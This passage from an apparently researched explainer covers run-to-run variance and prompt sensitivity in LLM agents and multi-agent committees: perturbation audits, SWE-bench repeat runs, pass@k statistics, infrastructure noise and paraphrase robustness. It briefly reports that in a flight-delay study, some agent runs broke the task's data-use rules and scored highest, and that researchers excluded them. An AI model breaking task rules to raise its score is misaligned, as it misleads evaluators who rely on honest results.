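They then chose five calls from the discussion and picked two low-margin tokens, one medium-margin token and one high-margin token from the first ten tokens of each. At each chosen token, they added a displacement once to the model's internal state after layer 27, a late layer, and let generation continue. They chose this layer because differences between reworded prompts were largest there. They varied the displacement's direction and its size, which ranged from 0.001 to 1.0 times the length of the state vector. Each combination of token, direction and size counted as a branch if the text changed within the next ten tokens.

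Low-margin tokens led to a branch in 604 of 5,120 rows (11.8%) and high-margin tokens in none of 2,560. Larger displacements caused more branches:

| Displacement, relative to the internal state | Low-margin rows that branched | High-margin rows that branched |
|---|---|---|
| None (replay only) | 0 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 (4.4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20%) | 0 of 320 |
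| 1.0 | 334 of 640 (52%) | 0 of 320 |

More than half of the branches thus came from displacements as large as the state itself, far larger than a rounding error. The experiment is also smaller than it looks, because its 5,120 low-margin rows come from only ten tokens, each disturbed hundreds of times, and its 2,560 high-margin rows come from five.

Further checks make it less likely that the contrast is specific to those tokens. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai repeated the test on words instead of punctuation and formatting, on five other policy questions, on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, and with neutral agent names. Between 5% and 17% of low-margin rows branched, compared with at most 0.3% of high-margin rows.

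#### Pushing towards a tie and away from it

Pushing an internal state in most directions barely affects the margin between the top two tokens. The researchers therefore calculated the margin's gradient, the direction in which it changes fastest. They pushed the state along this direction to narrow the margin and the opposite way to widen it, using the same tokens and push sizes. Narrowing the margin caused a branch in 43.3% of 360 rows, and widening it caused one in 2.5%.

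Elementary calculus predicts this result for very small pushes, as Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge. The test confirms that the prediction holds for larger pushes and for generated text too. It also shows that pushes of the same size are not all equally dangerous.

#### Following branches to the decision

In the last part of the audit, the researchers picked 15 branches at low-margin tokens and let the committee continue to the end of round 20. All 15 changed the later text. Four also changed an agent's recorded preferences or a decision, and three ended in a different final decision. Sixteen continuations without a disturbance reproduced every later message and the final state exactly, so chance variation can't explain these changes.

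In most of the 15 cases, the committee wrote different text but reached the same decision. Random displacements that caused a similar change in the text could also affect later agents, so the effect after a branch depends on the new text and how the other agents use it.

The researchers selected these 15 cases, so the three changed decisions (20%) can't be used to estimate how often branches change decisions. Even in a random sample of 15, three changes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%. Multiplying the 20% by the 86% from the length calculation would therefore be a mistake.

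The continuations also used only one 7-billion-parameter model, one policy question and one layer. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai say their displacements don't represent realistic hardware noise or prompt edits. Most importantly, they didn't run a matched comparison with a single agent or with agents that couldn't read each other's messages. The audit therefore shows that one token can change a committee's decision, but not that a committee amplifies the change more than one agent writing the same amount of text would.

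For practical audits, they recommend keeping exact replay records, checking the margins around important messages and continuing any branch to the end. The last step is the most informative because it shows whether the decision changed or only the wording.

### What can happen after a branch in a single agent

Two runs of a single agent can also diverge without changing the result. In experiments by Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in bfloat16 and float16 for only 26.2% of programming problems, but for 97.6% of them, both programs passed the tests or both failed. Correctness differed more often in mathematics. On 100 school problems, the same model got nine right only in bfloat16 and ten right only in float16, so its overall score changed only from 27% to 28%.

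The first token that differs between two runs can look unimportant. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) compares answers by Qwen-3.5-4B before and after the researchers suppressed one word of a mathematics problem. In 54.7% of cases, the first difference was an ordinary word rather than a number, a logical term or a name. The final answer changed in 23.0% of cases, more often from wrong to right (13.5%) than from right to wrong (4.6%). But the suppression lasted for the whole response, so these figures probably overstate the effect of changing a single token.

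An agent can also recover. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) examines tokens after which a model's chance of solving a problem drops sharply. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the chance fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one such token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to check its arithmetic. Of 358 solutions with at least one such drop, 32.4% still reached the correct answer. The token that lowers the chance of success may also come before the visible mistake, as it did in the Qwen3-4B solution, where neither drop coincided with the wrong calculation.

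### Which parts of a model stretch a difference

Jaca and colleagues studied how differences grow and shrink inside DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. A language model has a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. For each part of a layer, they calculated the Jacobian, a table of how much every output number changes when an input number changes slightly. From it they obtained the largest factor by which that part can stretch a small difference. They found a division of labour:

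- Attention, which combines information from different tokens, can stretch a difference in every layer. A small difference changes how much weight each earlier token receives, which in turn changes the result.
- The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, can also stretch a difference in every layer. In all but the first few layers it does so even for a difference in an average direction.
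- Normalization, which rescales the numbers to a standard size, counteracts this. It removes the part of the difference that points in the same direction as the state itself, and it shrinks the rest if the state has become large.
- The residual connection adds the input of each block to its output. It therefore carries a difference forward even where normalization has removed part of it from the block's input.

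When the researchers disturbed one token's representation, the difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. The results for a second model, Phi-4-mini, were similar.

A stretching factor above one doesn't by itself imply lasting growth, because it describes only the direction that one part stretches most. The next part may shrink differences in that direction. Farid found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch differences more, while the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned. To find out whether a difference keeps growing, one has to follow it through many steps.

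Jaca and colleagues added tiny differences to the representation of a prompt and compared the texts that the model generated. In about 90% of pairs, the internal difference stayed small or even shrank while the tokens still matched, then jumped, a pattern that exponential curves fit poorly. They therefore also counted the tokens before the first mismatch.

One paper describes the difference between runs as accumulating until it changes a token, whereas Chu and colleagues saw no growth before a branch. The experiments aren't directly comparable, since one group disturbed the prompt once and the other compared runs whose rounding differed at every step. Neither group found the steady exponential growth that would let a tester predict when runs will branch.

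Another experiment by Jaca and colleagues shows how a difference can disappear. They limited the model to a window of recent tokens and varied the window's length. With very short windows the runs parted almost at once, and with very long ones they parted later. With intermediate windows they never parted, because identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the disturbed prompt before it could change the output. A committee or pipeline that drops old messages might also lose a perturbation, but only if the perturbation hasn't yet changed the later text.

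### Whether this is chaos

The mathematical term "chaos" does fit the setting of *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, where a model repeatedly takes its own blend of candidate tokens as input after a fixed prompt. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop settles into repeating text at some temperatures and is chaotic at others.

When only the batch layout changed, 190 of 192 chaotic loops in the smallest model separated, typically close to the step that the Lyapunov exponent implied. The text differed in 173 of the chaotic loops but in only seven of 192 repeating ones. These runs used 64-bit arithmetic; in bfloat16, both kinds of loop separated within a few steps. The same work links chaos to margins, since the loop strongly amplifies differences where the top tokens are nearly tied and damps them where one token has a clear lead.

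The work describes ordinary generation, which produces one token at a time from a growing context, as "a different system". In one of its tests, changing the batch layout altered only 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to school mathematics problems under ordinary greedy decoding.

For ordinary agents, "chaos" is therefore an analogy. The evidence shows that a tiny internal change can lead to a completely different text, but not that differences grow at a stable exponential rate, which the mathematical term requires. Jaca and colleagues treat their exponents as diagnostic tools rather than precise properties of the model, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai don't claim that their committee is chaotic. Islam and colleagues use "chaotic regime" only for rounding errors within one pass through a model.

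## Running a single agent many times

Almost any two runs of an agent will diverge at some point. To learn how often this changes the result, researchers give the same agent the same task many times, reset the files and tools before each attempt, and compare how the attempts end. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome (whether the agent succeeds every time), trajectory (whether it takes similar actions in a similar order) and resources (how much time and money each attempt uses).

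Repeated runs of the same agent can be consistent in one respect and vary in another. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), seven runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with identical settings produced between 790 and 1,320 lines of source code for the same program, and between 41 and 626 lines of styling code. Six runs of the later Opus 4.7 varied less in the amount of styling code, at 273 to 395 lines, but their functional scores ranged from 39 to 42.

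### 60,000 attempts at 500 problems

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that users reported in open-source software. An agent edits the code, and automated tests decide whether its fix works. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of 12 set-ups, producing 60,000 trajectories averaging 31 tool calls each. The set-ups combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds (the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools) and two temperatures. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the percentage of problems solved over ten runs.

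| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

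The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the set-up. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 31.6% and 37.0%. This range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure to compare across studies. For ten normally distributed scores, the range is about 3.1 standard deviations on average.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) didn't reduce the spread in scores, since rounding on a shared server still makes the runs differ. The standard deviation was the same or higher in all six comparisons, but an estimate from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so this doesn't show that greedy decoding makes agents less consistent. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, did score lower with greedy decoding, losing 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

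### Early branches and the Django case

Bjarnason and colleagues also recorded where two runs of the same problem first differ, counting tokens from the end of the shared prompt. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. If the chance of diverging is the same at every token, a median of 56 corresponds to about 1.2% per token, near the top of the range that Chu and colleagues measured when the batch changed.

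These positions all lie within about the first 1% of a trajectory, so nearly all of the run happens after the branch. Yet many outcomes stay the same. For 49.1% of the problems, Devstral-2 with nano-agent succeeded in all five attempts. We can therefore infer little about an agent's reliability from where its runs first branch.

In one case, the two runs had opposite outcomes. The task was to let programmers loop over the pages of a Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B, with greedy decoding, wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory. The first put the new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error, and failed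 the tests. The second examined the code more carefully, found the right place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that cascades into a different strategy. That is plausible, but the two runs could also differ in everything after token 94, so the pair doesn't show that this phrase decided the outcome. If the agent solves the problem half the time, two runs will end in opposite outcomes half the time, even if the phrase has no effect. One could test the phrase by continuing many runs from each version and comparing their success rates.

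### Success in at least one attempt, or in all of them

The average success rate of a single attempt goes by the name pass@1. Two related measures describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has solved a task in c of m attempts, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

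pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if an agent succeeds in six of ten attempts, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Six of these pairs contain two failures and 15 contain two successes, so pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@5 matters when someone can check five attempts and keep a good one. Pass^5 matters when the agent must get the same kind of job right every time, and here it is less than half of pass@1.

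If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual pass@5 and pass^5 are much closer together because the agent solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

### How much spread chance alone produces

Bjarnason and colleagues write that longer trajectories show amplified variance, because early differences carry forward. Their scores can't test this, since they didn't compare short tasks with long ones. One can, however, calculate the spread that would arise if each attempt were an independent draw with a fixed chance of success. If task i has success probability pᵢ and the benchmark has N tasks, then:

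standard deviation of a run's score = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. It is largest, at 0.25, for a task that the agent solves half the time, and zero for a task that it always or never solves. Suppose the agent always or never solves 300 of 500 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 200. The standard deviation is then √(200 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.014, or 1.4 points. If it had a 50% chance on all 500, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points, the maximum for independent outcomes. All 12 measured values are below this maximum.

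The published pass rates allow a closer check. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the difference between pass@5 and pass^5 implies that five attempts include both successes and failures on 37.4% of problems. For a problem solved with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵, which is between 3.75 and 5 times p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) must then be between 0.075 and 0.100, so the standard deviation formula gives 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with a measured 1.5. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the same calculation gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, compared with a measured 1.1.

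Independent luck on individual problems thus accounts for nearly all of the spread. The formula does not include run length, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 problems is no evidence that variance grows with length.

Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the spread in an agent's overall score, because the share of tasks whose outcome flips between them is, on average, twice the mean of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web programming, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between two runs of one model at temperature 0, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) flipped for another model. If the tasks are independent, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the overall score. They may not be independent, because in one of the 50 projects the share of tasks solved fell from 25% to zero between the two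 runs. When tasks succeed or fail together, the true spread is larger than this estimate.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If two equally good agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between a single run of one and a single run of the other has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. One of them will lead by two points or more about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs that each agent needs with a standard formula:

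n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a run's score and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 1.5, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and halving the difference to one point quadruples that to 36. The calculation applies only to the 500 problems in the benchmark, so the agent that does better on them may not do better on others.

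One run is sometimes enough to tell which of two models does better. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), where agents write fast physics simulations, an Opus model reached at least half the reference speed on 64–66% of tasks in each of three runs, and a GPT model did so on 38–42%, so comparing any one run of each would give the same ranking.

Comparing agents is harder for a team that cares about a single task, because it has no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent program with an open-weight model 52 times each, and scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.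 With three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. Telling the pairings apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote.

Running the agent several times still helped, because the best of three programs typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single one. But in ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules on using data, and those runs included the seven highest-scoring ones. Picking the highest score would therefore tend to select a program that broke the rules, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such programs before choosing.

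### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent agents

Suppose two agents each score 50% on 100 questions. One always answers the same 50 correctly, and the other has an even chance on every question. To tell them apart, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose the intraclass correlation, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to assess the reliability of tests:

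ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The variance between tasks measures how much the average success rate differs across tasks. The variance within tasks measures how much the results of repeated attempts at the same task differ. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a task's success rate. The first agent has an ICC of 1 and the second has an ICC of 0. By convention, values above 0.75 count as good reliability and values below 0.5 as poor.

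Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a test of research and reasoning with tools. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. GPT-5's within-task variance on that level works out to 0.094. Because the level has only 26 questions, the formula for a run's score gives GPT-5 a standard deviation of six percentage points.

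The ICC depends on the questions as well as the agent, so it is easy to misread. An agent that solves every task 90% of the time has an ICC of zero, because the tasks don't differ in difficulty for that agent. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts, GPT-5 had a lower ICC than Qwen3-235B (0.50 against 0.62), but its answers were slightly more consistent, with a within-task variance of about 0.09 against 0.10. Testers should therefore report the within-task variance too, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. They should also give the number of attempts, since having few attempts inflates the ICC. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64.

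The two variances also show how to spend a limited budget. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the uncertainty about how well an agent does on tasks of this kind is:

variance of the average score = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (nT)

For a fixed number of attempts nT, the second term stays the same, so using as many different tasks as possible gives the smallest standard error. If the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. Repeated attempts are more useful when no more tasks are available, or when the tester wants to know about particular tasks.

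### Whether longer tasks vary more

The variance in outcomes between runs can increase with the number of steps even without amplification. For example, if an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and needs all of them to succeed, it completes a five-step task 77% of the time. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of completing the task, so here it is 0.18. With 14 steps the agent succeeds 49% of the time and the variance is 0.25, the maximum. With 50 steps it succeeds 8% of the time and the variance is 0.07. The variance rises and then falls, although differences between runs don't grow from one step to the next.

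*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured such a decline in success. Agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to find each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with 16. If all chains of a given length are equally hard, the variance in success between repeated runs is zero for the short chains and 0.11 for both of the longer ones. The experiment used older models and measured average success rather than differences between repeated runs. Its projections to other lengths are unreliable, because they give a success rate of 0.42 for eight steps at a reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 0.02.

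Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report a "variance amplification factor", which sounds like the missing evidence. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks, three times each, and divided the variance on tasks that take people more than half an hour by the variance on shorter ones. This is variance across tasks, not between runs of one task, and most of it follows from the average success rates:

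| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Ratio of p(1 − p) | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The factor is high for strong models because they sometimes fail on long tasks but rarely on short ones. It is low for weak models because they nearly always fail on long tasks. Khanal and colleagues interpret a high factor as a sign of capability. Human working time is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes, since some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

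Other comparisons give mixed results. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), giving DeepSeek-V4-Pro three attempts instead of one raised its success rate by 16.7 points on easy tasks, 15.4 on medium ones and 18.6 on hard ones, with no clear trend. GAIA tasks take at most five steps at the first level and any number at the third. Across the three levels, GPT-4o's within-task variance fell from 0.078 to 0.061 to 0.044 as its success rate dropped towards zero, while GPT-5's variance rose from 0.054 to 0.064 to 0.094.

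The GPT-5 result is the best hint that longer tasks make an agent less predictable. GPT-5's average accuracy stayed between 44% and 62%, a range in which the total variance hardly changes, so the falling accuracy doesn't explain the drop in predictability. But the third level has few questions, and they differ from the others in more than length.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue most explicitly, in *SaaS-Bench*, that repeated runs of the same agent diverge early. Their agents use a browser to attempt 106 tasks in 23 real business applications, and most tasks take more than 100 steps. They reset the applications before every run. On one personnel task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68 in three runs. On an expenses task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

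Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to a few decisions, such as which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form field, and whether to retry a failed action or move on. An agent that takes a bad path may run out of allowed steps before it can recover. They state that variance is highest on complex tasks with several applications, but give no figures. Only seven of the 106 tasks use a single application.

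One of their cases suggests another reason for large swings in score. Claude Opus 4.6 had to set up a company as a customer in an accounting program, but the form created an individual customer instead. The mistake itself lost one point out of 33, but four later checks, worth nine points, also failed because they required invoices, a payment and a balance under the company's name. Scores vary more when checks depend on the same choice. If ten equally weighted checks each pass or fail independently with even odds, the score has a standard deviation of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 if all ten depend on one choice. A mistake carried forward in this way would make scores vary even if two runs behaved identically after the choice.

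To show amplification in a single agent, researchers would have to compare short and long tasks with similar success rates, and measure how much the runs' actual work differs at fixed points after the branch. None of these studies did so.

### Repeated runs of the newest models

Even the newest agents rarely complete a hard task every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on 100 programming tasks that engineers had written for the study, giving partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that isn't statistically significant even after five runs.

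On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. The researchers deliberately chose difficult tasks, and this count doesn't distinguish tasks a model sometimes solves from tasks it never solves.

In *EvoWeb* (2026), the stronger of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 models were more consistent from run to run. The agent handles ten successive requests to change a web application and keeps its earlier code and conversation. Over three runs, Sol's average score was 0.622 (standard deviation 0.007), Terra's was 0.488 (0.032), and Luna's was 0.277 (0.043). Three runs give only a coarse estimate of the standard deviation, but the differences are large. Three models from one company don't establish a general rule.

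*AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 test scenarios. Fifteen scenarios passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall score still varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### When the machine changes the score

Repeated runs on one machine don't show how results vary between machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment from early 2026 with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The engineers varied only the computing resources, across six settings, and kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. The tightest setting stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power, even for a moment. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit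 than at the tightest setting.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise in success. The share of tasks that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, but the success rate didn't change beyond the noise, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between that setting and no limit, crashes fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost four. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than two of those four points must have come from agents doing things the limit had prevented.

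Some models begin a statistics task by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need little memory. A tight limit therefore favours the second approach, and more repetitions under the same limit would not average out this effect. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising the available memory fivefold added only 1.54 points to the score.

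Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the resources each task is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the machine stops the task. It advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the set-ups are known to match. Its engineers also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when busy, but they haven't measured the effect.

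The choice of scaffold can matter more than any of these. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, found that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, although part of that gap may be because the first allowed 500 tool calls and the second only 100. Epoch AI also found that some companies serving the same open-weight model cut off its answers early or reject requests when busy. Counting these errors as wrong answers makes the agent look less reliable than it is, so testers should log them separately from the agent's own failures.

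## Rewording the case put to a committee of agents

Running one prompt repeatedly shows how much an agent's output varies when the prompt stays the same. To test local stability, a tester also has to change the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer. If reruns of the same prompt give different results, the tester has to compare the spread across wordings with the spread across reruns of a single wording.

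### Writing changes that should not matter

Researchers usually have a language model write the reworded versions, and some of these accidentally change the meaning. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) checked paraphrases of 100 school mathematics problems in two ways. Each paraphrase had to entail the original, meaning that anyone who accepts the paraphrase must also accept the original. A language model acting as judge also had to confirm that the content and the answer were unchanged.

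The judge is necessary because a check for entailment in only one direction can accept a rewording that adds information. "The government has a spending cap of 2% of GDP" entails "the government has a spending cap", but a committee might respond to the two statements quite differently. Golsefid also measured how much of the text had changed, because a model asked for a strong paraphrase may produce a weak one.

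In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change to a question if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. That works for questions with an answer key, but a policy question has none, so someone has to read each version and decide whether it shifts the emphasis.

### How far wording moves a single model

The best-known early result is from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied only the prompt's layout, such as capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options, and not its wording. Across 53 tasks with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, with the now obsolete LLaMA-2-13B.

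Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many tests scored the probabilities the model assigned to each option rather than its written answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2, a small Google model, school science questions in 12 differently worded templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 points with probability scoring, but 0.5 points when a judge read the written answers.

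Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact, but their check by human readers suggests that some of it is real. The readers marked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

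Romanou and colleagues tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst version of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
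| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to any model except GPT-5. This result may overstate how well the models handle rewording, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions more uniform and easier to read.

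The researchers also split the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance between different wordings of the same question. The intraclass correlation makes a similar split, but uses repeated attempts instead of different wordings. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares also include ordinary variation between reruns, because the researchers ran each version only once.

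Reasoning before answering offers limited protection against small changes to a prompt. It cut the average number of points Claude Opus 4.5 lost to word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode on lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos, more than any other frontier configuration tested. Larger models aren't reliably steadier either. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on eight kinds of harmless change. The steadiest was one of the smaller models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, though the ranking is uncertain because the test used only 19 problems.

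### The order of the options

Swapping the order of the options is the cleanest perturbation because every word stays the same. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every question in the multiple-choice test MMLU at A, then B, then C, then D, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. For the small Qwen3-1.7B, the gap reached 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples. For GPT-5.2, it was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the type of prompt.

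Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to position, but their figures support this only up to about 32 billion parameters. The average gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 4.4 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for the far larger DeepSeek-V4. The gap also depended on language, rising to 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese. Long reasoning before the answer nearly removed the effect in the DeepSeek models.

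Committees often discuss questions of value, which have no correct answer to keep a model's judgment stable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse, to try to rank seven moral principles. They ran each of 30 sets of pairs (six levels of severity for each model) in both orders, with reasoning turned off. Reversing the order changed the result in 26 of the 30 sets. In one set, it moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

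The count of 26 overstates how unstable individual choices are. A ranking of seven principles rests on 21 pairwise choices, and changing any one of them alters the ranking or makes it inconsistent. If reversing the order flipped each choice independently with a probability of 10%, about 89% of rankings would change (1 − 0.9²¹), close to the 87% observed.

Averaging made the models look much steadier than they were. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

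Simple yes-or-no verdicts seem to withstand rewording better. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict on nine or ten of the ten pairs, with or without thinking. Ten pairs are too few to show whether flips are rare or fairly common. Rerunning identical wording also changed the verdict on up to seven of 100 scenarios, so rewording may not have caused the occasional flip.

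### Twenty wordings of one policy question

The main experiment on committees is the March 2026 study by Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim. They wrote 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. Each scenario offered three options, and a committee of five agents discussed it for 20 rounds and then made a recommendation.

In each round, every agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current state and the last 15 arguments. It replied with free text and a line stating its preferences, the same form used in the later audit.

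All agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding on a single GPU, and rerunning a committee on the same text reproduced the discussion exactly. The researchers prepared 20 versions of the case and checked by hand that each kept the meaning. The agents' instructions, the parser and the voting rule stayed the same, so any difference between two discussions came from the wording of the case.

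#### Measuring the distance between committees

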